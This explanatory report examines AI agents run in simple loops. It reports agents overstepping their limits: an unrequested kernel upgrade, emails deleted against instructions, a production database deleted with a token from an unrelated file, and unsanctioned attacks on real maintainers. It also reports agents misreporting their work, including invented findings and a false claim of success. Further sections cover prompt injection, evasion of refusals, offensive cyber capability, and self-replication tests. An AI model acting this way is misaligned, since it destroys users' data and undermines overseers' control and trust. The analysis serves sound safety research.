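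Shlegeris published the log as *agent_log.txt* (2024) under the user name bshlgrs. Several network scans failed, some because the scaffold cut off every command after 15 seconds. The agent then tried all 254 possible addresses and found one computer that accepted SSH, the standard program for logging in to another machine. The laptop already held the right key, so the agent logged in without a password.

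That completed the request, and Shlegeris told The Register that he had expected the agent to stop there. But the loop kept prompting the model for commands, and he had walked away and forgotten about it, according to his post as quoted by Neowin. The desktop's welcome message listed 227 available updates. After checking the disk space, running programs and system logs, the agent started upgrading 268 packages, including the kernel, the core of the operating system. It could do this because Shlegeris's account had administrator rights on the desktop.

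While the new kernel was still installing, the model advised letting the upgrade finish and, in the same message, gave a restart command with a warning to use it only afterward. The next attempt to connect failed, and two minutes later the desktop had restarted, still with the old kernel. A commenter on the log suggests that the scaffold ran the restart command despite the warning. The log fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The restart was the second of two commands in that message, and in another message with two commands, only the second produced any output. A scaffold that extracts commands with a text search would ignore any warning in the surrounding text.

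The agent then rebuilt the boot menu to include the new kernel. The output listed a start-up file for each of the older kernels but none for the new one, and Ubuntu, the desktop's operating system, normally needs that file. The agent called the update a success and restarted the machine, which did not start up again. Shlegeris had returned by then and was amused enough to let the agent continue.

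Nobody had asked for an upgrade, but the agent didn't break its instructions. It was instructed to carry on without the user whenever it could, it didn't need to ask before installing software, and it had no instruction to stop after logging in.

### OpenClaw and the lost instruction

OpenClaw gave similar agents to people who had never written a scaffold. It is an open-source personal agent, first released in November 2025, that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram. The user connects it to a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Krebs on Security (2026) describes rapid adoption of the program, which can have access to the user's computer, files and online services. By early March 2026, less than four months after its release, it had a remarkable 247,000 stars on GitHub. Stars are roughly bookmarks, so they don't show how many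 people ran it. One of its maintainers warned that it was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her main email account after trying it for weeks on a small test inbox. In the instruction quoted by TechBriefly (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent deleted more than 200 emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

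In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explains that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the summarising of older messages, and that the summary left out her instruction. If she is right, the weeks of successful testing couldn't have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

The story rests on Yue's own account, so the evidence is weaker than the publicity suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that a speaker at a technology conference said the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it reportedly tried to delete emails. Yue had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but thought she might have missed something. Lost text is a plausible cause, but nobody has published a log that would confirm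 it.

OpenClaw did have an emergency stop. According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that the program recognises a plain "stop" message. A command that the program itself recognises still works after the model has lost track of the conversation, but it is little use to someone who doesn't know the exact word.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing. Crane recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway.

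The agent needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the Railway account. The agent took nine seconds to delete the live customer database and the backups stored in the same volume, using a single request.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The latest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive contacted Crane. Railway had kept separate copies in case of disasters such as a data centre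 failure.

Crane blames Railway for issuing tokens without proper limits. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which to choose. As Abdelwahab describes them, those tokens limit which part of an account a program can reach, not what it can do there, so a token restricted to the live project might still have allowed the deletion. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay for programs.

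When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can fluently explain its earlier output whether or not the explanation is true. The agent also quoted a rule it was supposed to follow, which prohibited destructive commands. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the services an agent uses have to enforce the limits.

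### Instructions hidden in the data

Someone else can also misdirect an agent by planting instructions in text that it will read, which is called prompt injection. It works because the scaffold gives the model the user's request together with web pages, emails, files and command output, all as text. Labels can show which parts came from the user, and developers train models to give those parts more weight. But training doesn't guarantee that they will, and a model may still follow an instruction in a web page as if the user had given it.

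Suppose an agent sorts a user's mail, and a stranger sends a message telling it to forward certain emails to another address. A person would recognise the trick, but the agent might obey. It would use the user's login, so the request would look to the mail service like any other from that user. The attacker doesn't need to break into the computer or steal a password.

As Zechner warned, an agent that can read private data and reach the network can leak that data, and many useful jobs, such as answering email, need both abilities. Destroying data requires even less access, since the agent only has to read hostile text and have permission to delete.

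Users may also install the hostile text themselves. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, contain written instructions for the agent. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on skills that infected their users' computers.

### Precautions and what they cost

The usual precautions would have helped to different degrees in the three accidents:

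| Precaution | Shlegeris's desktop | Yue's email | Crane's database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on the user's computer | Little help, since the job was to reach another computer | Little help, since the agent had to reach the mailbox | Helpful only if it hid the file with the token |
| Narrow credentials | An account without administrator rights would have prevented the upgrade | Permission to read but not delete would have been enough for the job | A token that couldn't delete volumes would have prevented the loss |
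| Approval enforced by software | Would have worked if it covered administrator commands | Would have worked even after the instruction was lost | Would have worked if Railway had required it |
| Undo or separate backup | Would have saved the files, but not the time spent on repairs | Would have made deleted messages recoverable | Railway's separate copies saved the data |

A sandbox protects the machine the agent runs on, but it does little to protect a mailbox or a hosting account if the agent has the login. It also takes time to set up, and the user has to move files in and out or choose which folders to share. It is still a good default for programming, where the agent seldom needs anything outside the project folder.

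Narrow credentials would have made the biggest difference in these cases, because they limit the damage whatever caused the mistake. They also limit the damage from prompt injection. But someone has to create a separate credential for each job, replace it when it expires and work out which permission is missing when something fails. Using a single token for everything is much easier, and many services don't offer a permission as specific as "manage web addresses but delete nothing".

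Requiring approval for every command takes the most time. Suppose one command in a thousand is harmful, and the user needs ten seconds to judge each one. Reviewing a thousand commands to catch the harmful one would take almost three hours, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. If the scaffold asked only about the one command in fifty that looked irreversible, reviewing them would take a little over three minutes.

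However, a scaffold can't always detect which commands are irreversible. The agent deleted Crane's database with `curl`, a program that programmers constantly use to send harmless web requests. A filter for file deletions would have let the command through. Railway's server could have recognised the request much more easily, so the check belonged there.

Checks in the scaffold can also be faulty. Crane cites a Cursor employee who acknowledged a critical bug in a mode that was supposed to stop the agent from changing anything without the user's approval. In that case, the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands.

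Zechner gave no figures for his claim that most people switch approvals off, so it is unclear how common this is. Many users at least tell their agent to stop asking about particular commands. Claude Code saves these commands in a file, including any passwords they contain, and some users have published that file along with their code. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way in 1,994 public repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026).

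Backups and delayed deletion interrupt the user least, because they matter only after something has gone wrong. They take up storage space, and a backup has to be kept somewhere the agent can't access with its credentials. They don't help with leaks, because nobody can take back a password once it has been sent. None of these precautions will stop someone who uses an agent to harm other people, because that person can leave them out.

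### More operators, and less careful ones

Upgrading a Linux kernel or deleting a virtual disk from the command line used to take some training, and people usually learned along the way what could go wrong. An agent lets people do these things without that training. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's users were once mostly engineers, but that many now arrive through an agent, with a much wider range of experience. OpenClaw is also becoming accessible to less experienced users. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, made installation easier but left the sandbox off by default.

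A simple formula shows why this matters. Let $N$ be the number of people running agents, $r$ the number of runs per person each year, $q$ the chance that a run includes a mistaken destructive action, and $u$ the share of such actions that no safeguard blocks or reverses. The expected number of serious accidents per year is

$$A = N\,r\,q\,u$$

Suppose 10,000 fairly careful people each run an agent 100 times a year, one run in 10,000 includes a destructive mistake, and safeguards catch 90% of those mistakes. This gives 10 serious accidents a year. Now suppose models make these mistakes a tenth as often, but 300,000 people run agents at the same rate and their safeguards catch only 70% of the mistakes. Accidents rise to 90 a year, even though each run is less than a third as risky as before.

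These figures are invented, but they show how a low barrier to entry can increase total harm even as agents get safer. The least careful users matter most because safeguards catch few of their agents' mistakes. Expertise helps less than one might hope. Yue called her accident a rookie mistake, and Crane's happened with a leading model, a well-known paid product and safety rules in place. A ban on home-made scaffolds would have prevented only Shlegeris's accident.

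### Which accidents will better models prevent?

Better models should make fewer technical mistakes, since they are more likely to notice a missing start-up file or to check which system a disk belongs to before deleting it. Larger context windows also make compaction less frequent. But losing an instruction is partly the scaffold's fault, and the scaffold could help even today's models by copying the user's restrictions word for word into every summary.

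Going beyond the request is harder to predict. Developers can train models to ask before taking a drastic step, but training that rewards only finished tasks may teach them to work around every obstacle. More skill can also make such accidents worse. The agents of 2023 would probably have got stuck long before finding Crane's token and writing a valid deletion request.

Prompt injection could become less or more of a problem as models improve. A better model may recognise more hidden instructions, but if it is fooled, it can carry them out more competently. Attackers also adapt their text to whatever current models fail to recognise, so resistance to old attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones.

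Overly broad credentials and instant deletion are faults in the services that agents use, so better models won't remove them. These faults may even matter more as models improve, because people tend to give a reliable agent more access and check its work less often. Accidents could then happen in fewer runs but do more damage. Three cases aren't enough to tell whether this is already happening, because nobody has counted the similar runs that ended well.

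## Which dangerous tasks can models now carry out in a simple loop?

Current models with a shell and a short loop can break into many computer systems that have known weaknesses, and they increasingly find previously unknown weaknesses. In tests, they can also copy a working AI agent to another machine. In at least one real espionage campaign, a model did most of the hands-on work. But no one has shown that a model can support itself on the open internet, and the recorded harm is still smaller than the test results might suggest.

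Most of this evidence is about computer security, because an agent can do that work entirely through a terminal. In biology, a person still has to do the experiments, so the danger comes mainly from advice, which a chatbot can give without a loop. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on questions about fixing failed experiments. However, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, also found that agents still struggled to complete a common genetic engineering design task from start to finish.

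### One scaffold, ten models

The clearest early case of a capability threshold comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (April 2024), in which Fang, Bindu and colleagues built one agent and ran it with ten different models. The agent had 91 lines of code, not counting the LangChain library that supplied its loop. It could use a terminal, a web browser and a search engine, and write and run programs.

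Fang and colleagues tested ten models on 15 real flaws in open-source software, which they had reproduced in a sandbox. These were "one-day" flaws, which had been publicly described but which some users had not yet patched. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 within five tries. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none.

GPT-4 could not simply have remembered the answers, because it exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its training data ended. Its two failures may have had mundane causes. One flaw was in a website with menus that the agent couldn't operate, and the other had a detailed description in Chinese, although the agent's instructions were in English.

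GPT-4 succeeded on 40% of single tries, but an attacker can ignore the failures. A run cost $3.52 on average, so a successful attack cost about $8.80. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25 per flaw, based on a rough guess that each flaw takes half an hour.

GPT-4 did far worse without the published descriptions, when it had to find the flaws itself. It correctly identified five of the 15 but could exploit only one of them.

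The study leaves open how sudden the jump from zero to 87% was, because Fang and colleagues didn't test GPT-4's closest rivals, such as Claude 3 Opus, and the nine other models they tested were much weaker. All-or-nothing scoring also exaggerates the jump. A run took about 24 actions on average. If every action had to succeed, GPT-4's 40% success rate per run would mean that each action succeeded about 96% of the time, because $0.96^{24} \approx 0.4$. A model whose actions each succeeded 80% of the time would complete about one run in 200 ($0.8^{24} \approx 0.005$), so it would most likely fail all 75 runs (five for each of 15 flaws).

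A score of zero is therefore a poor measure of how far a model is from succeeding. The next model may go from no successes to many with only a moderate improvement at each step, so a developer that watches only the final score may get little warning.

### From known flaws to unknown ones

Fang and colleagues later overcame the limits they found in 2024. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes their follow-up, in which teams of agents shared information and exploited flaws without a published description.

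AISI sorts security tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. By late 2025, they completed half. Also in 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete a task requiring more than ten years of experience.

As with software repair, most of the progress over two years came from the models, but better scaffolds also helped. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, which raised its score on a set of security tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model needed about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

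Long attacks were harder for models. AISI also tests models on a simulated company network, where each stage requires several correct actions. In one such test in 2025, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom completed the other two. In 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from beginning to end.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released this autumn, is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. On its own, it found exploitable, previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems. It also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of this kind of work.

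Astra's perfect score overstates its ability. Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them (38%), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither model solved any in the hardest class. Skilled human attackers therefore probably still have an advantage against the best-defended targets, though most organisations are not that well defended.

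### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

Sandboxes have no security staff who might notice an intruder, so success in a test doesn't prove that an agent can attack a real organisation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented real case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and confirmed that the group had got into a handful of the organisations.

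Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions, such as when to move from looking for weaknesses to attacking, and which data to take. In one stage, for example, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results, so a single operator could supervise many intrusions at once.

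The agents also made mistakes that slowed the campaign. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although an agent can reduce the problem by trying a password before reporting that it works.

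The case is weaker evidence about what amateurs can do, because the group was well funded and built its own software to coordinate several copies of Claude Code, which is much more than a 60-line loop. However, most of the security tools it used were standard and freely available, and Anthropic expects less experienced groups to be able to run similar campaigns.

Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sells the model and can see only its own customers' activity. The company had an interest in looking vigilant, but the report also embarrassed it by showing that Claude's training to refuse harmful requests had failed when the operators passed the work off as legitimate security testing. The broad account is therefore credible, but the 80–90% figure deserves less trust because Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated it.

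### Can an agent copy itself?

An agent that could copy itself to new machines and pay for them would be very hard to shut down. Agents in the 2023 tests by Kinniment and colleagues were far from able to do this. In 2025, AISI published a more detailed benchmark, *RepliBench*, with 86 tasks in four areas: getting money and computing power, getting hold of a model's parameters, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. None of the five models first tested on it posed a credible threat of copying itself, but they completed many of the individual tasks.

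A model that can't do the benchmark's separate tasks probably can't copy itself, but AISI doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could do so in practice. Many of the outside services in the tasks, such as payment companies, are simulated.

Scores on RepliBench have risen quickly. On 11 of its 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. Models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection. These appear to be AISI's latest published RepliBench results, so they don't cover the much stronger models of 2026.

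An average of 60% can also conceal a very low chance of completing the whole sequence. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance at each of two early stages and a 30% chance at each of two later ones. Its average is 60%, but its chance of getting through all four in one attempt is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \approx 7\%$$

Improving the two weak stages would matter most. If their success rates also reached 90%, the average rate across stages would rise by half, but the chance of completing the whole sequence would rise ninefold, to 66%.

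A newer test covers much of the sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the nonprofit Palisade Research placed agents in a test network of vulnerable machines. To succeed, an agent had to break into another machine and start a working copy of itself there, including the model's parameters, the scaffold and the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Among older models, Opus 4 succeeded in 6% and GPT-5 in none. A successful copy could then attack the next machine.

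According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, agents running on Claude and GPT installed a copy of Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than copying themselves. Customers' agents have no access to the parameters of Claude or GPT. A small version of Qwen did copy itself, in 33% of attempts, and it ran on a single high-end graphics processor. This result is more worrying because nobody can withdraw Qwen.

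Palisade built the machines to be vulnerable and instructed the agents to copy themselves. The study measured ability under favourable conditions and did not test whether a model would copy itself unprompted. The copies also needed machines powerful enough to run them, which most office computers are not. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI spreading by itself.

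### Could a model support itself?

"Rogue replication" requires more than making a copy. METR uses the term for AI systems that can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate without people, and can avoid being shut down. In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged rogue replication very unlikely for any model that OpenAI might develop in the following six months, as long as progress stayed on trend.

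There were two reasons for that judgment. First, METR extrapolated the time horizons of OpenAI's models and found that they should stay below 20 hours even with fast progress, which it considered too low for the task. Second, agents did worse in real settings than in tests. Some could solve programming problems that take a person an hour, yet made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Hiding from fraud investigators and the police would require much greater reliability.

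The first reason no longer holds. The six months ended in May 2026, and by November the leading models' horizon was about a working week, twice METR's 20-hour ceiling. This doesn't show that models can now support themselves, because METR took a horizon below the ceiling as reassuring but never said that a model above it would succeed. The second reason is still plausible, since agents remain much less reliable at messy work, but alone it justifies less confidence than the two did together.

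METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It concluded that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Starting one inside a company is easier than surviving on the open internet, because the company already has the model's parameters and the computers to run them. An agent there could therefore skip some of the hardest parts of RepliBench.

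In October 2026, Anthropic warned that models were getting close to copying themselves to new hardware and keeping themselves running without a person, according to *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026* (Ganglani, 2026). This forecast deserves some weight because Anthropic has access to unreleased models, but it doesn't demonstrate that models can do these things.

### Attacks that nobody requested

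The spies told Claude what to attack, but agents have also attacked real targets without being told to. In July 2026, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with several models, giving the agents access to the open internet and turning off some safety filters to see what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

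Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. Agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

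The same month, OpenAI models being tested broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to a "highly capable" internal research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour before its release. This time a language model simulated the whole environment, so the agent couldn't affect real people. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra took unsanctioned attack actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at staying within its task. The rates don't show how often ordinary users would encounter such actions, because AISI had again switched off the filters meant to block them.

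### Limited harm so far

Although agents can find and exploit flaws cheaply, the share of published software flaws that attackers are known to have used has risen only slightly. The security company VulnCheck counted 422 such flaws out of more than 40,000 in 2025, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. The share was roughly 1.3% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

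Flaws that AI helped to find don't seem especially dangerous either. VulnCheck counted 1,061 of them in the same six months, and attackers had used 14, about the same share as for all flaws. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws so they can be fixed, had reported more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 had been published in the standard public list, and attackers had used one of those.

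These figures are evidence against the idea that AI has already caused a wave of break-ins through newly found flaws. But the number of recorded flaws grows every year, so even if attackers use the same share of them, they will use more flaws. For example, if the yearly total doubled to 80,000 and attackers used 1.3% of those flaws, that would be 1,040, about two and a half times the 2025 figure.

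The exploited share also counts flaws rather than victims, so it doesn't show when attackers use a single flaw against thousands of organisations. Nor does it show whether an attacker used an agent. A campaign that relied on stolen passwords or on flaws already in the count would leave it unchanged. If AI finds many minor flaws that nobody exploits, the share could stay flat while attacks became more common.

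Criminals may also be slow to adopt agents, because the strongest models are only months old and criminals whose present methods work have little reason to change them quickly. Meanwhile, defenders are taking longer to fix known flaws. Exploiting flaws was the most common way into an organisation in the data breaches that the telecoms company Verizon studied for its 2026 report, used in 31% of them, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). The median time to install a fix had risen from 32 days to 43. During those extra 11 days, an attacker's agent only needs to be able to exploit a flaw from its published description, as GPT-4 did in 2024.

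## Is the risk set by what models can do or by who can build an agent?

The risk of deliberate misuse depends mainly on what a model can do and how many people can use it. Who can build a scaffold matters much less, because almost anyone with access to a model can already get a scaffold. But this argument is incomplete for models that can almost do a dangerous task, and it covers only some of the harm that agents can do.

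### The argument in four steps

1. Scaffolds are short and public, and a current model can write one.
2. A model far below the ability that a dangerous task requires will fail at it in any scaffold.
3. A model well above that level will often succeed, even in a plain loop.
4. Restricting scaffolds would therefore prevent little harm.

The last part of the first premise became true only recently. In 2023, the programmer Thomas Broadley built a GPT-4 agent with a shell and a browser to repeat the tests by Kinniment and colleagues. One task was to write a language model agent. Broadley's *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* reports that GPT-4 wrote a script that wasn't sophisticated enough to complete the task. Scaffolds can now be simpler, so the same sort of script might work if it used a current model.

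The second premise is harder to establish, because nobody can try every scaffold. The nine weaker models that Fang and colleagues tested exploited none of the 15 flaws, but all nine ran in the same scaffold. The third premise has better support. GPT-4 exploited 13 of those flaws with a scaffold of 91 lines of code, and METR found that commercial scaffolds did not significantly outperform its own.

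People who test for dangerous abilities have long treated the scaffold as a small addition. In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes describes a test of whether a model can copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The testers write "a small amount of code" to turn the model into an agent, and may also train it further.

The premises don't cover a model just below or just above the required level, where a better scaffold could determine whether the agent succeeds.

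### How many attacks would succeed?

A simple formula shows what each kind of restriction can achieve. Let $N$ be the number of people who can run an agent on a given model, $m$ the share of them who want to use it for a particular attack, and $p$ the chance that such a person succeeds. If each of them tries once a year, the expected number of successful attacks per year is

$$E = N\,m\,p$$

Suppose ten million people can run agents and one in 100,000 has bad intentions, which gives 100 attempts a year. The table shows the result for a weak model, a strong one, and two ways of restricting the strong one. All the figures are invented.

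| Situation | People who can run an agent | Attempts | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, open to all | 10,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Strong model, open to all | 10,000,000 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Strong model, public scaffolds withdrawn | 9,500,000 | 95 | 30% | 28.5 |
| Strong model, limited to 10,000 people | 10,000 | 0.1 | 30% | 0.03 |

The third row assumes that withdrawing every public scaffold would stop one person in 20. That estimate is probably too high, since someone without a public scaffold only has to write 60 lines of code or ask a model to write them. A restriction on scaffolds would have to stop 999 people in every 1,000 to match the effect of limiting the model to 10,000 people.

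The last row assumes that the 10,000 are as well-meaning as the general public. Vetting should make them more trustworthy, but attackers would have a strong reason to get in, for example by stealing a login. If one ill-meaning person got through, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.03 to 0.3, still a hundredth of the figure for unrestricted access.

### Who gets around a limit on the model?

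In 2026, Anthropic and the US government each restricted a model in roughly this way. In April, Anthropic gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that secure important software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 12 June, the government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to withdraw public access to the successor, Mythos 5. Two weeks later, the government allowed more than 100 trusted American organisations to use the model, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

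Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cybersecurity work, while vetted security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer blocks. By the end of November, verified security teams in the US public sector could use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). All these measures control access to a model's abilities, and none depends on scaffolds being hard to get.

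Limits on access can also hurt defenders. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June order cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while Cisco and some other early testers kept access to the preview version.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this problem. A well-funded adversary who can't use a restricted model may steal it, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a comparable foreign one. If an actor of type $i$ finds a substitute at a constant rate $\lambda_i$ per year, the chance of having one after $t$ years is

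$$a_i(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

Commey assumes, rather than measures, baseline substitution rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At those rates, 61% of the adversaries but only 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after a year. Opportunistic attackers have few alternatives, so their rate may be close to zero.

This changes the last row of the table. Suppose 10 of the 100 people who mean harm belong to sophisticated groups. After a year, about six of them would have a substitute. If that substitute also gave a 30% chance of success, the expected number of successes would be about 1.9 a year instead of 0.03. The restriction would still prevent most of the 30 expected successes, but the attacks it failed to prevent would come from the most capable groups.

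Commey doesn't conclude that developers should release everything. Release also helps the opportunists, and nobody can recall a published model. In Commey's simulations, each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, performed best under some assumptions.

A limit on one model also becomes less effective as other models catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training lets more organisations afford a given level of ability, and lets those with the most money reach a higher one. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a dangerous ability first, which gives some warning before others follow. Costs can fall quickly. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, according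 to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024).

Using more computation when running a model can also narrow the gap. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that combines many attempts at a problem. With it, an open-weight Qwen model with only four billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Once an open-weight model can carry out the attack in the example, $N$ goes back up to ten million, or however many people can afford to run it.

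### Do released models have hidden abilities?

A model may be able to do more than anyone has yet gotten it to do. AI researchers call this unused ability an overhang. If the overhang is large, a better scaffold could make a released model dangerous without any new training.

In *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, points out that most of GPT-3's now-familiar abilities were unknown when OpenAI released it. Companies still put much more work into the next model than into understanding the current one. Alfour argues that by the time a safety test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, better use of it might already take the model far beyond that threshold.

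Several commenters on the post doubted that the overhang was large or growing. One thought it had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out much of the ability that used to require clever prompting. The same commenter guessed that enormous amounts of computation per task might give today's models the abilities of models 6 to 12 months in the future, but at an impractical cost. Another wrote that METR had gained little from its work on scaffolds compared with waiting six months for better models.

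A third suggested testing whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people got the most out of them. The older models fall short in software repair. Even with SWE-agent's editing tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower on SWE-bench Verified than its successor, Sonnet 4, did with only a shell, and far lower than Opus 4.5.

The overhang is probably larger in work that developers have trained for less. One commenter quotes Anthropic's account of an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop. Anthropic attributed many of Claude's mistakes to a lack of scaffolding and expected better tools to fix them. Alfour also replied that people who can't think of a hidden ability today shouldn't take much comfort from that, since in three years they will know much more about using models. This is a fair point, but it isn't an estimate of how much ability remains hidden.

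Its size matters a great deal, and so does the model's starting point. Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench from 42% to 78%, one of the largest gains on record from a change of scaffold. That multiplied the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by almost five. Suppose a new scaffold did the same for attacks:

| Chance with the old scaffold | Chance with the new scaffold | Expected successes from 100 attempts |
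|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | from 0.01 to 0.05 |
| 1% | 5% | from 1 to 5 |
| 10% | 35% | from 10 to 35 |

The weak model would need more than five successive gains of this size to reach 30%, while a model already at 10% needs only one. This calculation assumes that a scaffold multiplies the odds by the same amount at every level. That assumption fails when the old scaffold lacked something essential. For example, an agent without network access can't attack a remote server, however capable the model is, and adding that access may be enough for it to succeed.

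Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think that scaffolds may become more important. They accept that simple additions help good models less and less, but argue that elaborate scaffolds can help them more, because only a capable model can use a complex set of tools. Their example is Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a model a code browser and a debugger and became the first language model agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. They also note that once people know how to build a successful scaffold, that knowledge spreads freely.

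This is a good reason to keep testing models after release, but a poor one for restricting scaffolds, because instructions for building them spread freely and are very hard to contain. Goemans and colleagues concede that the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and they want controls on models to continue alongside other measures.

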